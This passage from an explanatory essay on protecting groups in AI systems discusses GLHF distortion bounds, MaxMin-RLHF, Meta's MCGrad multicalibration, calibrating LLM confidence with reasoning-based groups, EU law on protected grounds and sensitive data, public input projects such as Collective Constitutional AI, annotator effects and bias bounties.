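H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and T·p is the expected number of users from the group. With four replies, six groups, an allowed distance of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, bringing ε down to 0.1 takes about 194,000 comparisons from the group. With 600 groups it takes about 376,000, so having a hundred times as many groups only about doubles the data required. The group's mass matters more, since with six groups the developer needs about a million users in total if the mass is 0.2, but nearly ten million if it is 0.02.

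Winning comparisons is not the same as providing high utility. Brodkey and colleagues connect the two by assuming that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times a reply's utility as its score. A larger β means that choices follow utility more reliably. As the number of comparisons grows, each group's distortion is then at most

(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This limit is about 1.08 at β = 1, which guarantees a group 92% of its benchmark, and about 2.53 at β = 5, which guarantees only 39%. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. At β = 5, a difference in utility of 0.1 raises the chance of picking the better reply from 50% to 62%. A difference of 1, ten times as large, raises it to 99%, only about four times the increase. Many people with mild preferences can therefore outvote a few with strong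 ones. No algorithm that gets one comparison per user can improve on this limit in the worst case, when the group labels carry no information about preferences.

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. If nearly all members share a favourite reply and the policy is allowed to give that reply every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any fixed β. A value community would therefore gain more than a demographic group whose members want different things.

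Protecting every named group can leave the population as a whole less protected. Brodkey and colleagues imagine three equally common kinds of user who all want the same reply. One group contains the first two kinds, another contains the last two, and the policy gives that reply only to the second kind. Each group gets half its benchmark, a distortion of 2, but the population gets only a third, a distortion of 3, because the well-served users count towards both groups. Adding the whole population as a group gives it the same kind of guarantee.

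### Coffee and the colour of the sky

The first experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people whose self-rated coffee expertise was 1 to 4, people with children, and people who work from home. Brodkey and colleagues turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, then measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training.

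In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. Brodkey and colleagues combined the ratings to create 1,497 artificial respondents. The groups were everybody, people with no technical background, very technical people, those who prefer expressive writing, those who prefer direct writing, and the university-educated.

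The main comparison was with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for one lottery that no other lottery beats across the whole population. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group for everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

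For the worst-served group, a random coffee was better than the lottery that NLHF learned. When Brodkey and colleagues let the lotteries move further from the reference, NLHF served the population better but served older people, women and less expert drinkers worse, probably because its lottery moved towards the majority's favourites. GLHF's worst-group result improved under the same change, from 1.110 to 1.072.

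In these runs the higher-rated option always won, and in that case the theoretical limit on distortion is infinite. When choices were noisier (β = 4), GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, far below the limit of about 2.07.

The experiments probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. Brodkey and colleagues chose several groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group labels. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing replies to millions of prompts, and personas played by one model may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

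GLHF requires each person's group memberships during training and whenever it serves a reply. Coffee drinkers who did not report their age, for example, counted only towards the groups their other answers placed them in.

### Protecting only the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take a different approach to conflict between groups. They prove that training on a single reward model cannot represent diverse preferences adequately. Their method learns a mixture of reward models by alternating between sorting the preference data into groups and refitting each group's model. It then trains one policy to maximise

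min over groups u of E[ r_u(prompt, reply) ] − λ·D,

where r_u is the reward model of group u, D is the policy's distance from the starting model and λ sets the size of the penalty.

This objective protects whichever group has the lowest reward, however little that group can gain. Suppose the best possible welfare is 0.9 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the developer can choose between two policies.

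| Policy | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Distortion for A | Distortion for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.39 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The max-min rule selects the first policy, which gives A 0.40 less and B 0.01 more than the second does. Comparing each group with its own benchmark favours the second policy.

The max-min rule also needs rewards to be comparable across groups. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's model changes none of its predictions but can change which group counts as worst off. Distortion has a milder version of this problem because it assumes that a utility of zero means the same for everybody in a group. The coffee experiment set zero at the lowest rating.

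*MPO* (2025) reports that max-min training is also unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and takes a lot of compute, because it requires fitting several reward models. *SharedRep-RLHF* found that max-min training serves small minorities badly.

The max-min rule can still guide a choice when everyone must receive the same reply. If two groups want opposite replies and a single lottery over replies must serve both, at least one group gets no more than half its benchmark. GLHF avoids this only by giving the two groups different replies, which is possible for a chatbot but not for a platform with one public rule.

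## Can an algorithm choose the groups?

GLHF needs a list of groups, as do most programs for multicalibration. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that many engineers there struggled to write such a list and had no guidelines for it. Group definitions also have to change when laws or company policies do. Their program, MCGrad, takes a list of features instead and searches for the groups itself. In the example on MCGrad's software page, the user names the columns "country" and "content type". The program can then detect that scores for British videos are too high, even if nobody has defined them as a group.

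### How MCGrad searches

MCGrad uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, and cases with the same answers end up in the same endpoint, called a leaf. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting part of the error left by the trees before it.

MCGrad's trees can split cases by the current score as well as by the named features. In the earlier example, a group had 100 members scored 0.2, whose true rate was 0.4, and 100 scored 0.8, whose true rate was 0.6. Splitting only by membership reveals no error, because the group's average score is right, but splitting by score as well shows that the low scores are 0.2 too low and the high scores 0.2 too high. Including the score therefore lets MCGrad find violations of multicalibration as well as of multiaccuracy.

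The program works in rounds:

1. Set aside some of the labelled cases for checking.
2. On the remaining cases, fit a series of trees (94 by default) to the errors of the current scores, and add the trees' corrections to the scores' log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)).
3. Multiply all the log-odds by one factor, usually close to 1, because the small steps tend to stop short.
4. Measure the log loss on the cases set aside. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the loss fell, feed the new scores back in and return to step 2. Otherwise discard the round and stop.
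5. Run the accepted number of rounds again on all the labelled cases.

Suppose the invented toxicity filter had scored 10,000 comments at 0.6, a fifth of them in the dialect, with the same true rates as before. Each default tree removes about 3% of the remaining gap between the scores and the true rates, so the first set of 94 trees would lower the dialect comments' scores to about 0.32, close to their true rate of 0.3, and raise the other comments' scores to about 0.67.

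More rounds are often necessary because corrected cases move to new scores, where the combined errors may form new patterns. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the calibration error of the worst group more than doubled on six of 11 public datasets. If the first round fails to reduce the loss, the program returns the original scores.

Running the method for too many rounds makes it fit noise. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, tested it on five datasets. Error on new data was lowest within two rounds for the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round for the two with more than 20,000. On the smaller datasets, further rounds raised the error by up to about a third. Their theory suggests that the useful number of rounds grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times the data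 would support twice as many rounds.

### Results at Meta

Meta's models on one platform already used Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with the same curve, regardless of group. Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live tests on 27 of these models, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24.

On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved on 88.7% of 120 models in the first test and on 80.3% of 65 models in a later one. The median improvements were small, at 1.4% and 0.9%. In the later test, log loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst tenth of models. The researchers traced most of the bad results they examined to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing the training and test data from different populations. Early stopping offers little protection if the cases set aside differ from those the model is later used on.

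These results show that MCGrad usually improves predictions overall, but log loss is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show how any one group fared. The evidence about groups comes from the 11 public datasets, on which Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with the 2017 algorithm and another tree-based method. They gave the other two methods a list of fewer than 15 groups, and gave MCGrad only features.

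| Groups checked | MCGrad had the lowest error on | Average reduction in error: MCGrad | Other tree method | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large set of feature combinations | 10 of 11 datasets | 56% | 12% | 1% |
| The groups on the list | 5 of 11 datasets | 54% | 51% | 36% |

MCGrad's large lead in the first row is partly due to the test, because the other methods were not given most of those groups. On the listed groups, the other tree method did nearly as well. MCGrad's clearest advantage there is speed. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the other methods took 1,292 and 5,019.

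### What the features and settings rule out

Barlow and Titherington (2026) write in *Beyond average*, a London School of Economics article about MCGrad, that multicalibration covers subgroups "never explicitly defined". MCGrad does this only for groups that its trees can form. Haimovich and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, MCGrad stops exactly when no permitted tree is correlated with the remaining errors on the training data. An engineer who lets the trees use only country and content type therefore excludes dialect, except where those two features reveal it. No search can use features that are missing from the data.

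MCGrad's default settings exclude more groups. According to the software's documentation, *Methods Module*, a leaf must hold at least 160 cases and a tree may have at most five leaves. A group with 0.5% of all cases therefore needs a dataset of about 32,000 labelled cases to fill a leaf. Five leaves allow four splits, so each leaf has at most four conditions, including any on the score. In the earlier example with five coin-toss attributes, the rate was exactly 0.5 in every conjunction of four attributes, so none of these trees would detect an error, although every score was off by 0.3.

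Trees can also miss patterns they can express, because they grow one split at a time and keep a split only if it reduces the loss. In the example with insults and laughing emojis, half the comments were toxic whether or not they contained an insult, and the same was true of emojis. Splitting on either feature first doesn't reduce the loss, so the tree never reaches the second split that would reveal the banter. Real data are seldom so evenly balanced, and a slight imbalance is enough for a first split to reduce the loss.

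Tax and colleagues describe another safeguard that makes small groups harder to find. It requires the sum of v(1 − v) over the cases in a leaf to reach a minimum, which they set at 20. At a score v of 0.5, a leaf needs 80 cases to reach it, but at 0.01 it needs about 2,000. The rule prevents the program from pushing scores to 0 or 1 on little evidence, but it also means a filter for rare harms can correct only fairly large groups.

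Early stopping may also fail to prevent harm to a small group. If a round lowers the loss by 0.01 for 99% of cases and raises it by 0.3 for the other 1%, the average loss falls by 0.0069 and the program accepts the round. According to the documentation, users can instead stop based on a measure of multicalibration error.

### Finding groups of prompts

Meta's records already had columns such as country, but a prompt to a language model is only text. In 2024, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* created features for prompts in two ways. It converted prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then clustered them. It also had a language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The aim was to find groups related to whether the model's answer was correct.

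The researchers tested the second method by school subject, without giving the algorithm the subjects. For law, the average squared calibration error across four language models fell from 0.126 to 0.0085. Fitting a single curve to all answers, without any groups, reduced the error to 0.0096, so most of the gain in law came from ordinary calibration. The guarantee does not cover prompts designed to mislead the model.

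Other researchers choose groups because the groups themselves matter. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had language models write biographies, split the texts into individual claims, and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. They grouped the claims by traits of the person described, such as sex. Standard methods gave good confidence scores overall but not within these groups, and using the group information improved the scores. A guarantee for these groups protects the people described in the biographies, who may never see the text, rather than its readers.

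### External and internal importance

Fedorova and colleagues give names to these two reasons for including a group. A group is externally important if calibration on it is itself a requirement, as it might be for medical questions. It is internally important if it contains information about the predictor's errors that the required groups lack, even if nobody cares about the group for its own sake.

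Their formal definition uses the greedy algorithm, which always makes the correction that reduces squared error most. Run it first on the required groups alone. An additional group is internally important if either of these holds:

- At some step, a correction to the additional group would have reduced the error more than the one the algorithm chose.
- The finished predictor still fails the calibration test on the additional group.

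Fedorova and colleagues prove that additional groups can lower the final squared error only if they are internally important. But internal importance does not ensure a lower error. They show this with the three equally common cases used earlier to illustrate what happens to cases outside the collection. The required group contains the first two, and the additional group contains all three.

| Case | True rate | Initial score | Final score, required group only | Final score, both groups |
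|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When the algorithm uses both groups, the largest immediate gain comes from raising the first and third cases together to their average rate, 0.8, which is already the second case's score. The first and second cases now have the same score and belong to the same groups, so no later correction can separate them, even if a stricter tolerance allowed more corrections. The mean squared distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with 0.05 when the algorithm used only the required group.

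### Groups based on written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues tested internally important groups on the language model Qwen3-8B, which answered questions from four benchmarks after writing out its reasoning. To get the initial confidence score, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They used clusters of similar questions as the required topic groups.

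The additional groups came from ten of the earlier diagnostic questions about reasoning. Another language model, Gemma4-31B, answered them from the reasoning alone, without seeing the correct answer or the confidence score. The table shows the mean squared error on new questions.

| Benchmark | Topic groups only | Reasoning groups only | Both | Reduction from adding reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
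| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the topics added almost nothing once the reasoning groups were in the collection. PopQA was the exception, since topics alone did better there than reasoning alone. Cruder groups based on the length of the reasoning and on words such as "perhaps" and "however" also reduced the error on all four benchmarks, but by less.

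The earlier computer-security example, with accuracies of 50.0% and 90.6% at similar confidence, comes from the MMLU test and includes only 87 answers. The difference is still more than four times its standard error, but the researchers picked this example from many topics and score bands.

Corrections based on reasoning also transferred better to other kinds of question. Fedorova and colleagues fitted predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all twelve combinations. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups helped every time. The hardest transfer was from PopQA, where Qwen3-8B got 21% of questions right, to MMLU, where it got 83% right. Topic corrections raised the squared error from 0.233 to 0.432, while reasoning corrections left it almost unchanged at 0.240.

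The method requires only a stable relationship between the model's written reasoning and its errors, so it can work even if the reasoning doesn't show how the model really reached its answer. Retraining the model may change that relationship, in which case the developer would have to fit the corrections again.

### Does an error make a group worth protecting?

Finding an error in a group gives us a way to improve the predictor, but not a reason to protect the group. For example, if the group consists of answers whose reasoning weighed several options, nobody has a claim to protection on their behalf. A search might also find that a toxicity filter gives scores that are too low to comments that new accounts post between two and four in the morning. Correcting those scores would make the filter more accurate, but it would also hide more of those users' comments.

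The size of a group also affects whether the search finds it. Suppose every case has a score of 0.5. One group has 10,000 cases and scores that are 0.02 too high, and another has 100 cases and scores that are 0.15 too high. Tax and colleagues measure a group's error by the strength of the statistical evidence for it. They divide the gap by its expected noise, which gives 4 for the large group and 3 for the small one. The greedy algorithm also corrects the large group first, because it multiplies the squared gap by the group's share of cases. Both rules are sensible ways to find reliable improvements, but they rank the small group second even though its members have the more serious complaint.

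Adding internally important groups can make the predictions worse for a required group. Fedorova and colleagues also applied their method to BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot responses. Adding fifteen reasoning groups to the topics lowered the overall squared error from 0.107 to 0.102, but raised the squared calibration error of the worst topic from 0.068 to 0.106, a typical gap of 0.33 instead of 0.26. With only ten reasoning groups, the worst topic's error was 0.062. The standard errors are about 0.02, so some of the increase may be noise. Still, a developer who looked only at overall error would have preferred the version with fifteen.

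A group may also need the guarantee when a search finds no error in its scores, because corrections for other groups can make those scores inaccurate. Suppose a predictor gives a confidence of 0.8 to 1,000 answers whose reasoning expresses doubt. Of these, 100 are about medicine and 80% of them are correct, while only 60% of the other 900 are. A search finds no error in the medical scores, but it does find that only 62% of the doubtful answers overall are correct, and lowers all their scores to 0.62. The medical scores are now 0.18 too low. If medicine had been in the collection from the start, the algorithm would have had to restore them to 0.8.

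A detected error can still draw attention to people whom nobody had thought to protect. If the search finds that harmless comments with certain spellings get high toxicity scores, and the spellings turn out to belong to a dialect, its speakers have a strong case for protection. That case depends on how they are affected when the filter hides their comments, and someone has to investigate and judge those effects.

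A developer can list the required groups and let an algorithm search for others. In MCGrad, this means including membership in each required group as a feature. The program may still miss a small group or stop too early, so the developer also has to check each required group on fresh data. The developer cannot use the program to determine which groups belong on the list or who has the authority to put them there.

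## Who should decide which groups are protected?

Naming a community protects it only if several other choices also favor it. Five of these choices look technical, and engineers often make them without thinking of them as choices about people.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | How it can leave a community out |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Engineers, within privacy law | The predictor cannot tell members from other people |
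| Function class | Authors of the software, through its default settings | No permitted test picks the community out |
| Minimum size | Engineers, or the default settings again | The community has too few labelled cases to count |
| Tolerance | Engineers | Large errors still pass |
| Annotators | Whoever buys the labels | The scores match what outsiders think |

Suppose a regulator requires a toxicity filter to be multicalibrated on a dialect that makes up 0.5% of comments. If the developer chooses a mass-weighted tolerance of 0.01, the filter meets the requirement no matter what scores it gives those comments. A rule that names the groups but lets the developer set the tolerance may therefore not constrain the developer at all.

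Choosing the tolerance and minimum group size involves both a statistical question and a moral one. A statistician can say how precisely 200 labels measure a group's true rate, but engineers have no special authority to decide how large an error the group's members should have to accept.

### Developers

There are good reasons to let developers make part of the decision, since they hold the data, know which features the predictor receives, and can correct a score soon after somebody finds an error. But they also have reasons to avoid adding groups, because they pay for the labels and each new group is another test they might fail. Tax and colleagues point out that some developers want only better predictions overall and have no particular group in mind.

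In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that draw on intersectionality. Most reduced intersectionality to optimising a metric over demographic subgroups, with little discussion of the social setting. Ovalle and colleagues argue that power over AI systems lies in human choices about design, data and deployment, and that researchers should design systems with groups that AI has harmed instead of guessing who has been excluded. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) start from Kong's complaint about arbitrary groups and reach a similar view.

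### Which groups does the law name?

Legislators have an authority that developers lack, because voters can remove them and courts can enforce their decisions. The EU's equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A developer who includes groups defined by each of these characteristics has a defensible minimum, but the list is short and hard to extend.

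*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes how the European Court of Justice has refused to add to the list of protected grounds. In the Kaltoft case, the court held that obesity is protected only where it amounts to a disability. In Parris, a pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a civil partner only if the couple had registered before the member turned 60. The claimant could not have done so because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he reached that age. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognise a new category that combined them.

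A multicalibration collection can easily include the combination that the court rejected. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give a formula for what is special about such cases. For two yes/no attributes, write P(1,1) for the rate of favourable decisions among people with both, P(1,0) and P(0,1) for the rates among people with only one, and P(0,0) for the rate among people with neither. The interaction is

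P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0).

The interaction between two attributes is zero when their effects add up. The classifier that accepts only black men and white women has an interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, although neither race nor sex alone makes any difference. Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions with different kinds of bias and found that existing metrics of intersectional fairness responded more strongly to effects that add up than to a pure interaction. Calibration on "black women" avoids this weakness because it tests that group's scores directly, whatever the source of the error.

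The law can also block a correction for a group it names. US lenders may not use race in a credit decision, so a lender whose scores are too low for Black applicants can't simply raise those applicants' scores because of their race. The agnostic multicalibration of Haghtalab and colleagues suits this situation better because it uses group membership to train and test the predictor but never as an input.

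### Groups that algorithms create

Wachter is mainly concerned with groups that no legislator had in mind. Companies already sort people into dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers and gamblers to decide which advertisement or price to show them. Other groups have no name, because software defines them by mouse movements or by how often people use certain words. Unless somebody can link one of these groups to a protected trait, its members have no claim under anti-discrimination law.

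She tries three ways of bringing these groups under existing law, and all of them fail. The groups mostly lack the features that mark a protected trait, such as being hard to change, a history of oppression or a shared social identity. Under many legal theories, discrimination is wrong because the decision-maker regards a group as inferior, but the decision-maker doesn't regard dog owners that way. A law that aims to reduce inequality between groups needs evidence that one group is worse off, and that evidence may not exist for a group that lasts a week.

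Wachter's own argument starts from what people need to plan their lives. Somebody who knows that a university selects on grades can work for better grades, but nobody can work towards a better pattern of mouse movements, especially without knowing that it matters or whether it will still matter next month. She calls this artificial immutability, since in practice people can no more escape the group than they could change an inborn trait. Explaining the criterion to them would not be enough, because they still could not control it.

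Wachter's argument is a problem for automatic multicalibration, which creates groups of the kind she describes. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a repayment score of at least 0.7, and a search finds a group of frequent gamers who score 0.72 although only 68% of them repay. The program lowers their scores to 0.68, and the lender turns them all down. The correction is accurate, but from Wachter's point of view it is also the harm. A developer who accepts her argument could let a discovered group change people's scores only if those people can understand the criterion and do something about it, though this would make the scores somewhat less accurate.

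### What data may a developer use?

A list of protected groups is of little use to a developer who is not allowed to record who belongs to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, on conditions that included deleting the data afterwards. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since widened the exception. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

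The European Commission had proposed letting providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to counter bias, with safeguards, according to a Council of the EU summary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for a narrower rule that would still require such processing to be strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the final law as extending the legal basis to cases where the data are strictly necessary for detecting and mitigating bias, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says it covers "certain" bias-detection processing. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves general data protection law in force except where Article 4a, which contains the new rule, or Article 59 provides otherwise.

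Sensitive data in this sense include political opinions and religious beliefs, so the exception covers some traits close to people's values. It removes one obstacle to auditing, but it doesn't require anyone to test a group, and people may still decline to say what they believe. The exception probably doesn't cover a system like GLHF, which uses information about a user's community every time it answers, because choosing a reply to suit someone's religion is hard to describe as detecting bias.

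### Expert categories and the constructivist objection

Experts can also supply the list. Psychologists have inventories of values, such as Schwartz's, and statistical offices have categories of race and ethnicity. A standard list makes audits of different systems comparable, and a developer can't easily adapt it to hide a weakness. But experts in a category may not know how a content filter affects the people in it, and averaging over a label such as "Asian" can mask important differences within it.

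Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), which criticizes research that defines fairness with causal models. Such a model of university admissions might include an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if people first had a sex and it then influenced where they applied. Researchers who use such a model assume that this effect could change while the meaning of sex stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. Part of being a woman in a given society is facing certain expectations about work, family and study. Without any of those expectations, the category would no longer be the one that people discriminate by.

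The technical part of this objection doesn't apply to multicalibration, which involves no causal claim and only compares scores with outcomes among the cases that somebody recorded as female. But it still matters what the record means, because "female" can refer to how people describe themselves, how strangers see them or what their documents say.

Suppose 100 applicants describe themselves as members of a minority, and strangers recognise 60 of them as members. A predictor's scores are 0.3 too low for those 60 and correct for the other 40. An audit that groups applicants by self-description finds that scores are 0.18 too low on average. If the developer raises all 100 scores by 0.18, the scores of the 60 are still 0.12 too low, and those of the other 40 are now 0.18 too high.

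A designer can choose how to record group membership based on the harm in question. Perceived membership is the better measure for discrimination by strangers, while self-reported membership is probably better for values. Recording both, where people consent, would have revealed the two subgroups in the example.

Dai and colleagues present their clustering method as another response. It groups people by comparing them with the rest of the population for a particular prediction task, so the groups can differ from task to task. They call this a more constructivist view than fixed demographic categories, but admit that it doesn't fully resolve the problem. Two people with similar features may have had very different lives, and somebody still has to choose the features it compares.

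### Asking communities and the public

Members of a community often know things about it that no dataset contains, such as which words are insults only when outsiders use them. That is the best argument for giving them authority over their own category and the labels for it. But it is hard to tell who speaks for a community, especially one without an organisation, and members may disagree with whoever does. Taking part also carries risks. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) summarises a workshop on queer people's experience of AI, where participants worried about being outed and having to look at harmful content. They also worried that companies running their own bias programmes have a conflict of interest, and wanted communities to own the programmes instead.

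A developer can also ask the general public. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, helped write principles for a language model. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

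Polis forms opinion groups from the votes alone. It treats each person's votes as a list of numbers, reduces the lists to two dimensions, and clusters people who lie close together. In this case it found two groups, which agreed on most statements. The organisers selected principles using a measure that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement.

If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 65% of both groups support scores 0.42. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of voters, overall support for the two statements is nearly the same, at 62% and 65%. Scoring this way prevents a majority from imposing a principle on a minority, but it also prevents the minority from getting a principle of its own.

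Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a standard test that covers nine social dimensions. But the project produced one set of principles for everyone and did not guarantee anything to either opinion group.

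A developer could add the opinion groups to a multicalibration collection. They are closer to value communities than demographic groups are, and nobody has to name them in advance. But two clusters are very coarse. A community that makes up 2% of the population would have had about 20 members among the participants, and the clustering would almost certainly have merged them into a larger group. Users who never voted would also have to respond to some of the statements before the system could assign them to a group.

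OpenAI followed in 2025 with a project on collective alignment. It asked about 1,000 people worldwide to rank replies to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its written rules for its models. The participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they disagreed. In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The replies offered also limit what participants can express. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries, which found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

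### Whose ratings shape the model?

Ali and colleagues also measured how much the choice of annotators matters. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate five replies each to prompts about gender. Participants rated toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness on five-point scales, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

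Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the ratings themselves. Agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so none of these groups had a common view.

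The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, and scored the models with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046. One explanation is that ratings from a group that already finds the replies acceptable change the model less. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness, which agreed with human experts in 85% of cases but may not match every group's.

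How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that developers should preserve it. The table supports preserving disagreement over taking majority votes, and supports it even more strongly over discarding disputed replies. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every one, even though an average hides who disagreed with whom. Lower overall toxicity is therefore weak evidence that a model serves the groups that disagree. To get stronger evidence, a developer would have to keep each rater's group memberships with their ratings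 and test the predictions for each group separately.

### How a left-out group could enter later

Whoever draws up the first list will miss somebody. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, therefore give a role to anyone who can demonstrate an error. A bias bounty is a reward for finding unfair behaviour in an AI system, modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for security flaws. Their version works as follows:

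1. A challenger submits a function that identifies the members of a group, together with a model that makes better predictions for them.
2. The organiser tests both on labelled cases that the challengers have not seen, and multiplies the group's mass by the reduction in its average loss.
3. The organiser accepts the submission if the product is at least three quarters of ε, the smallest gain that the programme promises to recognise.
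4. The updated system uses the challenger's model for members of the group and the old model for everybody else.
5. If the update makes predictions worse for a group that entered earlier, the system returns that group to an earlier version that served it better.

For the invented filter that scored every comment 0.6, a challenger could submit the group "comments in the dialect" and a model that scores them all 0.3. This would reduce the squared error by 0.018, the same amount as the multicalibration algorithm's first correction. The developer need not have thought of the dialect beforehand.

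The challenger must supply a better model because some errors can't be fixed. Face recognition does badly on blurred photographs, for example, but not because the developer neglected them. The challenger must also supply a function that identifies the group, not just a list of bad cases, so that they can't pick out unlucky examples.

### The guard against repeated testing

If the organiser reported exact results for every attempt, a challenger could keep adjusting a submission until it fitted the test cases by luck. Globus-Harris and colleagues let challengers learn only whether a submission was accepted. Every genuine acceptance lowers the loss by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε of them. Nearly all the answers in a long contest are therefore "no", and a list of answers like that reveals very little about the test cases. For U submissions and a probability δ of any wrong verdict,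 this many labelled test cases are enough:

n = 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³.

The number of labelled comments a programme needs depends much more on the size of the gain it promises to recognise than on the number of submissions. With 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, recognising the dialect's gain of 0.018 takes about 118 million labelled comments. If the dialect made up 2% of comments instead of 20%, the gain would be 0.0018 and the programme would need a thousand times as many. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the requirement by only 65%. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention a refinement that adds noise to the tests, but it would reduce the 118 million only to about 16 million.

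These are worst-case bounds, and a real programme could probably manage with far fewer labels. Still, for a small group it makes more sense to collect new labels than to reuse a general test set. To confirm that 0.6 is too high for comments whose true rate is 0.3, the organiser only needs to estimate the rate to within 0.15. By Hoeffding's inequality, 82 newly labelled comments in the dialect are enough, at the same 5% risk. Each challenge would need a new batch of labels, so somebody would have to screen out frivolous challenges.

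The order of submissions can matter too. Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted the same 11 demographic groups in two orders to a model that predicted employment in New York. Different groups were accepted each time. The final overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the two orders, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

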